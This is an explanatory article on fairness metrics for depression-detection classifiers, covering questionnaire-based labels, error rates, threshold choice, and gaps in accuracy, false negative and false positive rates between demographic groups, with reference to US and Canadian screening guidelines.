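# Fairness metrics for depression-detection classifiers: gaps in accuracy, false negative rate and false positive rate between demographic groups

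## What a depression classifier predicts and how its errors are counted

A depression classifier is a program that uses data such as phone logs, recorded speech or medical records to label each person as likely depressed or not. Fairness metrics compare how often the program errs in different demographic groups, such as women and men. The simplest compares accuracy, the share of people the program labels correctly. Two others compare the false negative rate, which is the share of depressed people whom the program misses, and the false positive rate, which is the share of people without depression whom it labels as likely depressed.

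Developers build depression classifiers because depression is common and doctors often miss it. Major depressive disorder, the main clinical form, means at least two weeks of persistent sadness or lost interest in everyday activities. It affected 7.8% of American adults in 2019, according to *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), a guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises clinicians. The panel recommends screening all adults for depression and cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified.

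### From raw data to a flag

Some classifiers use data from phones and wearables. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released four years of such data from 497 students at one American university. For ten weeks each spring, an app logged the students' locations, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, while a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. Software then reduced the logs to daily figures, such as hours asleep or the number of times a student unlocked the phone at night. Those two figures correlated most strongly with depression scores, at above 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Because each signal is only weakly related to depression, the classifiers combine many.

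Other classifiers work from conversation. The dataset researchers use most often for this, DAIC-WOZ, holds 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes, conducted by a virtual interviewer that a hidden operator controlled. According to *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024), each interview comes with a sound recording, a transcript and, in place of video that could identify people, measurements of facial landmarks, gaze and head position. A classifier may use any or all of these. Many studies use text alone, and classifiers that read health records use past diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a model outside the laboratory, using data from a large American health insurer and care provider. The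 model analyses both the sound and the wording of speech.

Whatever the input, the classifier usually computes a risk score first, which is higher for people it rates as more likely to be depressed. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses R for the score, t for the threshold and Ŷ (read "Y hat") for the prediction. If R is above t, then Ŷ = 1 and the classifier flags the person. Otherwise Ŷ = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, someone who scores 0.62 is flagged and someone who scores 0.45 is not. People choose the threshold, and their choice affects who is flagged.

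### Where the label comes from

Researchers count a classifier's errors by comparing its predictions with a label, written Y, where Y = 1 means "depressed". The label is sometimes a clinician's diagnosis, but far more often it comes from a questionnaire the person filled in, with the score converted to yes or no at a cutoff.

Student phone-sensing studies commonly use the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), which has 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 63. *Does categorizing scale scores with cutoff points affect hypothesis-testing results?* gives the usual bands as 0 to 13 for minimal depression and 14 to 19 for mild. The phone studies therefore set their cutoff at 13 and classify anyone above it as having "at least mild" symptoms. Xu and colleagues count scores above 13 as positive, but Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), who audited eight classifiers on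 the same students in *Illuminating the Unseen*, describe the positive group as those with 13 or more. A student who scores exactly 13 therefore counts as depressed only under the second definition. Under the first, about 40% of the end-of-term questionnaires were positive.

Interview datasets use the PHQ-8, the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a total of 10 or more out of 24 makes the label positive. The PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* cites a pooled analysis that compared this PHQ-8 cutoff with diagnostic interviews. The cutoff correctly classified 86% of people with major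 depression and 86% of those without.

A PHQ-8 score of 10 indicates more serious symptoms than a BDI-II score just above 13, so "depressed" includes milder cases in the student studies than in the interview studies. This difference alone makes error rates from the two sets of studies hard to compare directly.

Neither label is a diagnosis. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) drew on a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans, of whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. Of these high scorers, 49.7% met the questionnaire's own, stricter criteria for major depressive disorder, 23.9% met its criteria for some other depressive disorder, and 3.5% showed no sign of depression. A classifier trained on PHQ-8 labels is a further step from a diagnosis because it predicts the questionnaire's result. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews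 via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes its task as predicting a "screening-derived label, rather than independent clinical diagnosis". A flag is therefore a screening result, and under the USPSTF guideline every positive screen should lead to further assessment to confirm or rule out the diagnosis. Every rate below treats the labels as correct, although they contain errors, possibly more for some groups than for others.

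### One group of 1,000 people

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people, of whom 300 are depressed according to the label. The numbers are invented. It flags 240 of the 300, and it also flags 70 of the 700 who are not depressed. Every person falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed (Y = 1) | 240 true positives | 60 false negatives | 300 |
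| Not depressed (Y = 0) | 70 false positives | 630 true negatives | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. They differ in which people go into the denominator.

| Measure | Definition | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of everyone who is depressed | P(Y = 1) | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of depressed people not flagged | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1) | 60 / 300 = 20% |
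| True positive rate (TPR), sensitivity or recall | Share of depressed people flagged | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people without depression flagged | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) | 70 / 700 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) or precision | Share of flagged people who are depressed | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) | 240 / 310 = 77% |
| Accuracy | Share of everyone the classifier gets right | P(Ŷ = Y) | 870 / 1,000 = 87% |
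| Balanced accuracy | Average of TPR and (1 minus FPR) | | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 |

FNR and PPV are easy to confuse. FNR is the share of depressed people the classifier misses, while PPV is the share of flagged people who are depressed. A patient who has just been flagged cares about PPV, the chance that the flag is right, which here is a little better than three in four.

Accuracy combines the two error rates, each weighted by how many people it applies to:

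1 − accuracy = prevalence × FNR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

In the example that is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.13. The formula shows why accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. A program that flagged nobody would have an FNR of 100% and an FPR of zero, but it would still be right about 70% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the value for any program that gives everyone the same answer. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Estevez, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), about 69% of the people in the recorded interviews were not depressed. The random forest models, which average the votes of many decision trees, reached accuracies of 65 to 67%, no better than flagging nobody. The best model, a small neural network, reached 82%.

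The invented classifier, at 87%, is somewhat better than the average classifier that works from spoken or written language. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of such classifiers and found an average accuracy of 0.80, a TPR of 0.76, a PPV of 0.78 and a balanced accuracy of 0.71, though not every study reported every measure. The invented classifier is also much better than most phone-sensing classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran their eight on four years of student data, six had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.61 in every year, and the other two ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

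### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold for the same 1,000 people doesn't change their risk scores, but the classifier flags more of them, both with and without depression. Raising it flags fewer of both.

| Threshold | Depressed people missed | False alarms | FNR | FPR | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 | 175 | 10% | 25% | 61% | 79.5% |
| Original | 60 | 70 | 20% | 10% | 77% | 87% |
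| Higher | 120 | 28 | 40% | 4% | 87% | 85.2% |

The lower threshold finds 30 more depressed people than the original one but raises 105 more false alarms, or 3.5 for each additional person found. Accuracy falls only because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a ten-minute talk with a nurse, but probably not if it goes on an employer's file.

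Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should follow from this kind of medical reasoning, and that choosing the value that maximises some statistic is a mistake. In their example, surgeons often operate extensively on ovarian tumours once the estimated risk of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Estevez and colleagues put the same idea into a formula by multiplying the miss term and the false-alarm term of the accuracy equation by separate weights. They recommend that anyone who deploys such a tool give misses the larger weight, although their own fairness analysis weights the two equally.

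The threshold can have a very large effect on error rates in practice. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews under many different instructions, 880 combinations in all, and counted a PHQ-8 rating of 10 or more as a positive screen. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well. Each had an AUC of about 80%, meaning it would score a randomly chosen depressed participant above a randomly chosen non-depressed one about 80% of the time. But Mistral's ratings were generally higher. Per 100 people, 30 of them depressed, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 (an FNR of 47% and an FPR of 11%), while Mistral would flag 80 and miss 1 (an FNR of 3% and an FPR of 73%).

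Small technical choices had similar effects. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. An FNR or FPR, or a gap between groups in either rate, therefore applies to a classifier at a particular threshold and in a particular set-up.

### Comparing groups

A denotes the group a person belongs to, and the characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues compared students by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and whether they were the first in their family to attend college. They meant to include disability but had too few disabled students. Estevez and colleagues compared people by gender and age. Such groups are often coarse. In the student audit, "non-male" combines women with transgender and genderqueer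 students, and "non-white" covers Black, Asian, Latinx and biracial students, so a single rate can average over subgroups whose rates differ considerably.

If a screening tool misses more depressed people in one group, more of that group go without the follow-up that leads to treatment. Black and Hispanic patients in primary care are already less likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, according to the USPSTF guideline. A higher rate of false alarms in one group causes its members more needless referrals and worry.

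Each rate in the table of measures can be calculated for one group by adding the condition A = a. For example, the FNR for women is P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1 and A = woman). A disparity, or gap, is the difference in one of these rates between two groups, and it means little unless the reader knows which group has the higher rate. If a classifier misses 26% of depressed women and 20% of depressed men, the FNR is 6 percentage points higher for women. An FNR gap is calculated from only the depressed members of each group, an FPR gap from only those who are not depressed, and an accuracy gap from everyone.

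## Accuracy disparity and the errors it can hide

Accuracy disparity is the difference in accuracy between two groups, P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = b). Researchers call a gap of zero "overall accuracy equality", a term that *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) applies to tools that predict how offenders will behave. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) also defines the disparity as a difference.

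Some depression studies use a ratio instead. *U-Fair* (2025) divides women's accuracy by men's and treats anything from 0.80 to 1.20 as fair. This range allows large gaps in error rates. If accuracy is 95% for men and 77% for women, the ratio is 0.81, which counts as fair, although the classifier is wrong about women more than four times as often as about men. The range also treats the two groups differently, because swapping their accuracies would give a ratio of 1.23, which counts as unfair.

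### Where an accuracy gap comes from

Rearranged, the earlier equation for a classifier's mistakes gives the accuracy for any group:

accuracy = 1 − [prevalence × FNR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR]

Each group has its own prevalence, FNR and FPR, and a difference in any of the three can produce an accuracy gap. Suppose that both error rates are the same in groups a and b. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then leaves

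accuracy in b − accuracy in a = (prevalence in a − prevalence in b) × (FNR − FPR)

A classifier with the same FNR and FPR in both groups can therefore still have an accuracy gap, and its direction depends on which of the two rates is higher. Lin compared two language models, and Qwen's FNR was well above its FPR while Mistral's was far below. If each model kept its error rates in a group with 30% prevalence and a group with 10%, Qwen would be 7 percentage points less accurate in the higher-prevalence group, and Mistral would be 14 points more accurate.

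*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) derives the general result that, when prevalence differs between groups, a classifier can have equal accuracy and equalized odds (the same FNR and FPR in every group) only if its FNR equals its FPR. Under equalized odds, the accuracy gap between two groups is the difference in their prevalence multiplied by the difference between FNR and FPR. FNR and FPR can differ by at most 1, so a difference in prevalence alone cannot produce an accuracy gap larger than that difference. If the gap is larger, the error rates must differ between groups.

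Prevalence can differ even between two parts of one dataset. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), 38.1% of the women and 24.1% of the men in the DAIC-WOZ training data are depressed, compared with about 30% of each in the test data. A classifier that missed half of all depressed people and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, whatever their gender, would be 5.6 points less accurate for women than for men in the training data, but almost equally accurate for both in the test data. A classifier that flagged nobody would also be almost equally accurate for both in the test data, at about 70%, but would miss all 14 depressed people.

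### Two worked cases

Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier invented example are younger adults, 300 of whom are depressed. The same classifier also screens 1,000 older adults, 100 of whom are depressed. The table shows two possible outcomes for the older adults.

| | Younger adults | Older adults, same error rates | Older adults, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 300 | 100 | 100 |
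| Depressed people missed | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| False alarms | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% | 87% |

With the same error rates, accuracy is 2 percentage points higher for older adults, although the classifier misses 20% of depressed people at any age. Accuracy is higher only because a larger share of older adults are not depressed, and the classifier is wrong less often for people without depression.

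The classifier makes 130 mistakes among the 1,000 people in each age group, so the accuracy disparity is zero. But it misses 70% of depressed older adults and only 20% of depressed younger ones. The lower FPR for older adults offsets the extra missed cases because it applies to the 900 without depression, while the FNR applies to the 100 with it. The rarer depression is in a group, the less a high FNR affects that group's accuracy.

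### Balanced accuracy, F1 and expected cost

Researchers often replace accuracy with a measure better suited to unequal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people. The next table applies several of these measures to the same three columns. "Normalised" is explained below. Costs are per person screened, and a false alarm counts as 1.

| | Younger adults | Older adults, same error rates | Older adults, same accuracy |
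|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Expected cost, a miss costs 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Normalised | 0.43 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Expected cost, a miss costs 5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Normalised | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Normalised, a miss costs 5, prevalence set to 20% for all | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so it does not depend on prevalence. Groups with equal error rates have equal balanced accuracy, and it falls sharply for older adults when the classifier misses 70% of those who are depressed. But it can still hide differences in error rates, since an FNR of 40% with an FPR of 10% gives 0.75, and so does an FNR of 10% with an FPR of 40%. Averaging can also make gaps look smaller. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025), a neural network had a balanced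 accuracy of 0.72 for women and 0.66 for men, a gap of 6 points, while its TPR gap was 14 points.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that balanced accuracy also implicitly weights each error by the inverse of how common the person's true class is, depressed or not depressed. One missed younger adult then counts as much as 2.3 false alarms and one missed older adult as much as nine, a difference few people would choose.

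**F1** is the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In counts, it is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the misses and the false alarms. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes it as a function of TPR, FPR and prevalence, which can be rearranged as

F1 = 2 × prevalence × TPR / [prevalence × (1 + TPR) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR]

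F1 depends on prevalence because PPV does, so where depression is rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms and F1 is lower. In the table, F1 is 20 points lower for older adults than for younger ones, although their error rates are the same. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives the medical example of a test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, which has an F1 of 60% at 20% prevalence, 52% at 12.5% and 46% at 9%. Ferrer likens comparing F1 across datasets with different prevalence to comparing accuracy on one with balanced accuracy on the other. The same problem arises when comparing demographic groups, so an F1 gap on its own is poor evidence of unfairness.

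**Expected cost** is the weighted form of the accuracy equation that Estevez and colleagues use:

expected cost = c_FN × prevalence × FNR + c_FP × (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Here c_FN is the cost of a miss and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. If both are 1, the expected cost is 1 − accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues note that in medicine the two errors almost never do equal harm and that a miss is typically worse. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all yes/no decisions and advises against F1. With c_FN = 5 and c_FP = 1, the expected cost is 0.37 for younger adults and 0.41 for older ones, although accuracy is 87% in both groups.

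That gap is still small, because there are fewer depressed older adults to miss. A common adjustment is to divide the expected cost by that of a baseline that ignores the data and flags either everyone or nobody, whichever has the lower expected cost. Ferrer points out that a normalised cost above 1 means the classifier does worse than this baseline. If false negatives and false positives have equal costs, the older adults with the same error rates as younger ones have a normalised cost of 1.10. The classifier makes 110 mistakes among them, while flagging none of them would produce 100, and this isn't apparent from its 89% accuracy.

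When groups are compared, however, normalising removes one effect of prevalence but introduces another. Two groups with identical error rates but different prevalence have normalised costs of 0.43 and 1.10 when both types of error cost the same, and 0.53 and 0.38 when a miss costs five times as much, so the group with the higher cost changes. Ferrer solves this by using the same prevalence and the same costs for every dataset. With prevalence set to 20% for everyone, the normalised cost is 0.35 for both groups with the same error rates and 0.94 for the older adults, whom the classifier often misses.

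Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues and Assel and Vickers recommend for judging whether a model is worth using, has a similar drawback for comparing groups. It equals prevalence minus expected loss, with the loss from a miss set to 1, so its maximum is the group's prevalence. At a threshold of 10%, which weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, net benefit is 0.23 for the younger adults and 0.07 for older adults with the same error rates.

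### A gender gap in speech-based detection

Estevez and colleagues used normalised expected cost to compare women and men in the extended DAIC-WOZ interviews. They trained on 80% of the participants and tested on the rest, 24 women and 30 men. Their best model, the neural network with 82% accuracy, used 15 speech features, and the most influential was how long the person took to reply. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, its normalised expected cost was 0.53 overall, 0.64 for women and 0.40 for men.

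Estevez and colleagues do not report accuracy by gender, but their figures fit a test set in which 10 of the 24 women and 8 of the 30 men were depressed. If so, the network made on average 6.4 mistakes about women and 3.2 about men, for accuracies of roughly 73% and 89%. This 16-point gap is slightly larger than the 15-point difference in prevalence, so prevalence cannot account for all of it. The network's false negative rate, false positive rate or both must also have differed between women and men in this sample.

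The figures don't show which error rate differed. The 6.4 mistakes about women could all be misses, which would make the false negative rate 64%, or all false alarms, which would make the false positive rate 46%. The difference matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the mistakes about women were all false alarms and those about men all misses, counting a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm would reverse the result, to 0.46 for women and 0.73 for men.

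The sample is also very small. Estevez and colleagues report a spread of ±0.05 for women and ±0.10 for men, but this is the variation over ten training runs tested on the same 54 people, so it does not show how much the result would change with different people. Two fewer mistakes about women would have lowered their cost to 0.44, close to the men's 0.40. Three other versions of the network used the same design but chose features differently. Two of them had a lower cost for women than for men, though none of the three did much better than flagging nobody.

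Splitting the sample by age as well leaves groups of 6 to 17 people. The cost was higher for women than for men among those under 30 (0.67 against 0.33) and those aged 30 to 45 (0.83 against 0.37), but lower among those over 45 (0.37 against 0.55). The reversal in the oldest group probably comes from the normalising, which divides by the number of depressed people, three among the women and two among the men. The figures fit an average of 1.1 mistakes for both the 10 older women and the 17 older men, so the network was wrong about a larger share of the women. Estevez and colleagues warn that the groups are small and unbalanced. Their result is a reason to test speech classifiers for a gender gap on more people, but it is weak evidence about how large the gap is.

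### When to report an accuracy gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, because even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ in prevalence or other ways. They suggest comparing each group's accuracy with the whole population's, reweighted to match the group's prevalence. For the two age groups with 87% accuracy, the reweighted figure is 84.6% for younger adults and 89.4% for older ones, so the classifier does 2.4 points better than expected for the younger group and 2.4 points worse for the older. For the two groups with the same error rates, both differences are zero.

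This adjustment has limits. Pfohl and colleagues show that prevalence fully explains an accuracy gap only if the model does not use group membership as an input and the data are similar across groups, both for people with depression and for people without it. The adjusted gap is also much smaller than the gap in FNRs, at 2.4 points either way when the FNRs are 50 points apart.

Accuracy disparity is a reasonable main metric when a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm, because it then shows which group the classifier harms more per person. The two harms are rarely equal in depression screening. Zhang and colleagues sensibly report accuracy disparity alongside the gaps in FNR and FPR. They rejected demographic parity, which requires flagging the same share of each group, because depression is more common in some groups than in others, but differences in prevalence distort accuracy disparity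 too. Anyone reporting an accuracy gap should therefore give each group's prevalence, FNR and FPR. Readers can calculate accuracy from those three figures, but they can't calculate the error rates from accuracy alone.

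## False negative and false positive rate disparities

The disparity in false negative rate (FNR) between groups a and b is the difference between two conditional probabilities:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The disparity in false positive rate (FPR) is the same calculation for wrong flags among people without depression:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A positive result means group a has the higher rate. In the invented example where accuracy was 87% in both age groups, the FNR was 50 percentage points higher for older adults, and the FPR was 3.3 points higher for younger adults.

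Of the 2,000 people in the example, only the 400 with a depression label count towards the FNR gap, and only the other 1,600 count towards the FPR gap, so neither gap changes with prevalence alone, unlike the accuracy gap. But each is calculated from fewer people than the accuracy gap, and the FNR gap usually from the fewest because depressed people are usually the minority.

Many papers report the gap in TPR instead of the gap in FNR. A TPR that is 50 points lower for older adults is the same finding as an FNR that is 50 points higher. Equal PPV across groups is a separate criterion, called predictive parity.

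### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity, that require such gaps to be zero. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction does not depend on group among people with the same label. For a yes/no prediction, this means every group has the same TPR and the same FPR. Equal opportunity requires only the same TPR. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of depressed people in both age groups but wrongly flags 10% of younger adults without depression and 30% of older ones satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) defines equal opportunity as equal FNRs and recommends it when misses are a greater worry than false alarms.

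In Hardt and colleagues' examples, Y = 1 is an "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and equal opportunity gives everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. Depression is not an advantage, so the analogy works only if being flagged benefits people with depression. It probably does in a clinic that follows up its flags. If an employer used the same program on job applicants, a flag would be a penalty, and applicants without depression who were flagged would have the most to lose from a biased program. The FPR gap would then be closer to what Hardt and colleagues meant. Some work on criminal justice, where a flag marks a person as likely to reoffend, uses "equality of opportunity" to mean equal FPRs.

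A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria. It would fail demographic parity wherever depression is more common in one group than in another, which Hardt and colleagues consider a flaw in that criterion. They also argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly served group to the organisation making the decisions. An organisation cannot meet equalized odds by predicting well only for the majority, so it has a reason to collect better data on other groups.

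If the risk scores satisfy equalized odds, meaning that the distribution of scores among depressed people is the same in every group, as is the distribution among people without depression, then the gaps in false negative rate and false positive rate are zero at every threshold. Otherwise, gaps that are zero at one threshold may not be zero at another. For example, a classifier could miss 20% of depressed women and 20% of depressed men at a threshold of 0.5, but 50% of the women and 30% of the men at 0.6, if more of the women scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

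Error rates alone are not enough to identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the label, the prediction and the group, and they prove that situations people might judge quite differently can produce identical figures. For example, the same higher FNR for men could arise because the training data held too few depressed men or because depressed men say less about their mood in interviews, and these causes call for different remedies.

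### After a miss

When a classifier misses a depressed person, nobody gets a prompt to assess the person further or offer treatment. Care is already often delayed, and only 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive it within a year of onset, according to the full statement of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023).

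A false negative may also remove the chance for a clinician to ask about suicide when following up a flag. Of people who die by suicide, 83% saw a primary care clinician in the previous year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis in their records in the month before death. However, the USPSTF judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether screening adults for suicide risk does more good than harm, so it would be wrong to convert an FNR gap into a number of deaths.

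The harm of a false negative depends on what care a correct flag would have led to, which is often less than one might expect. Garcia and colleagues studied American primary care patients who screened positive for depression. According to HCPLive's *Study identifies depression treatment gaps by ethnicity age suicidal risk* (2024), 38% of them got an antidepressant or a mental health referral straight away, and 70% had one within eight weeks. Among patients who reported suicidal thoughts, the shares were 44% and 75%. ConsultantLive's report under the same title adds that clinicians were less likely to act when patients had completed the questionnaire through an online portal, which a phone-based classifier resembles more than it does an in-person visit. The investigators warned against using portal screening in isolation.

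Treatment rates are lower where nobody organises follow-up. *Effectiveness of health checkup with depression screening on depression treatment and outcomes* (2023) examined a programme in Taiwan in which people fill in a questionnaire at a general health check. Only 10.8% of those who screened positive received treatment during the study. According to the paper, this low rate partly explains why screening had only a small effect on psychiatric hospital admissions.

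*Does a Mobile Phone Depression-Screening App Motivate Mobile Phone Users* (2016) describes the situation closest to that of a phone-based classifier. Of 2,538 people who used the app, 741 scored 11 or more on its questionnaire, and 322 of these had no earlier diagnosis. The app reminded them to see a professional, and 239 answered follow-up questions. Of those 239, 91 had talked to a health professional about the score, and 27 (about one in nine) said they were diagnosed with depression as a result. The share may be lower among those who ignored the reminders.

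Evidence on what happens after a positive depression screen is limited, even for well-established screening programmes. *Patient outcomes following positive depression screening in a postpartum clinic* (Jethwa, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes referrals and outcomes after the usual six-week postnatal screen as "incompletely characterized". Where few flagged people reach treatment, closing a gap in false negative rate still helps the group whose cases are missed more often, but by less than the size of the gap suggests.

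### After a false alarm

*Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), a guideline from the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, illustrates how common false alarms are. If 11 of every 100 adults have major depression and all 100 fill in the PHQ-9, a cutoff of 10 identifies 9 of the 11, misses 2 and wrongly flags 13 of the other 89. The FNR is 18% and the FPR 15%, and more than half of the 22 people with a positive result do not have major depression.

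There is disagreement about what happens to those 13. The panel's draft described a false positive as someone who goes on to a psychiatric evaluation that finds no depression. In review comments published by the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025), one outside reader objected that Canadian family doctors would not send the "vast majority" of patients for such an evaluation. If the reader is right, a false positive usually leads to a longer conversation with a family doctor. The guideline also warns of unnecessary referrals, unneeded diagnoses, and time taken from patients with known mental health problems, in a country where mental health care is hard to get.

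Direct evidence of harm from screening is scarce. The Canadian panel found no trial that reported on it. The USPSTF found one, which recorded no adverse events among 462 postpartum patients, and saw no sign in the other screening trials that screening made any outcome worse. It rates the likely harms of psychotherapy as small at most and those of antidepressants as moderate at most. In discussing screening for suicide risk, it says false positives might lead to needless referrals and treatment, with their costs, and to labelling, anxiety and stigma.

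All of those trials took place in clinics, where a professional can interview the person and withdraw the suspicion, although a note of it may stay in the record. Depression classifiers may be used elsewhere. If a university analyses its students' phones, or a company its employees' calls, an institution with power over the person learns of a supposed illness, and perhaps no clinician will ever check the flag. Someone flagged by mistake might then lose a job or a place on a course. The reassuring results from clinics don't cover these settings, where an FPR gap would expose one group more than another to a risk that nobody has measured.

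### Two task forces, two answers

Whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends partly on whether screening helps at all, and the American and Canadian panels disagree about that. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults, with a B grade, which means at least moderate certainty of a worthwhile benefit. It drew on 17 trials with 18,437 participants. In the eight trials that measured depression or marked symptoms about six months later, the odds of having them were 40% lower in the screened groups, but average symptom scores did not clearly differ. Most of the programmes also added help with managing patients' care, and only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened control group. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the added care.

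*Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (Lang, Gray and LeBlanc, 2025), a Canadian panel's update of a 2013 guideline, recommends against screening adults with a questionnaire and a cutoff. The panel relied on three trials. One gave moderately certain evidence that screening has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the evidence from the other two was very uncertain. The panel still made its recommendation a strong one because its policy is to advise against measures that would certainly use important resources and have no demonstrated benefit. The advice covers people at raised risk, but not those who have a history of depression or whose doctor already suspects it.

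An earlier trial in Canadian family practices had a similar result. In *Depression Outcomes in Adults Attending Family Practice Were Not Improved by Screening* (2017), Silverstone, Rittenbach and colleagues gave doctors their patients' PHQ-9 scores before the appointment, except in the control group, and tested several kinds of treatment for those with high scores. After 12 weeks, the patients' depression had improved no more than in the control group. But 12 weeks is short, and the American panel mostly looked at results after six months or more.

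The American recommendation still stands in December 2026. The US health department named eight new members to the panel in September (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026), and in November the panel met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists the drafts on the agenda as cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression, so general depression screening was not among them. The grade matters in practice because most American insurers must cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient.

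Both panels assessed questionnaires, and neither has assessed classifiers that use speech or phone data. A classifier trained to predict a PHQ-8 result is unlikely to help patients more than the questionnaire does, unless it reaches people who would never fill one in.

### Should a miss count for more?

The usual view, which Estevez and colleagues share, is that false negatives should count for more than false positives. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, picked the models for their fairness analysis by sensitivity because a missed suicide attempt is so serious. For depression, one argument is that treatment works. In the studies that the USPSTF reviewed, psychotherapy reduced symptoms by 0.42 standard deviations in primary care patients, a small to moderate effect. Another is that a further assessment can correct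 a false alarm within days or weeks, whereas a miss may go uncorrected for years because doctors also overlook about half of all cases.

However, a miss harms someone only to the extent that a correct flag would have changed something. In the Canadian figures, a questionnaire produces 13 false alarms for the 9 depressed people it finds. That would be worthwhile if finding the nine improved their health, but the Canadian panel doubts that it does. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)*, an English study from 2025, cites a World Health Organization study of 15 cities in which patients whose depression went unrecognised had milder symptoms to begin with and no worse outcomes. It also cites later studies suggesting that a significant minority of people who might benefit from treatment still go undetected.

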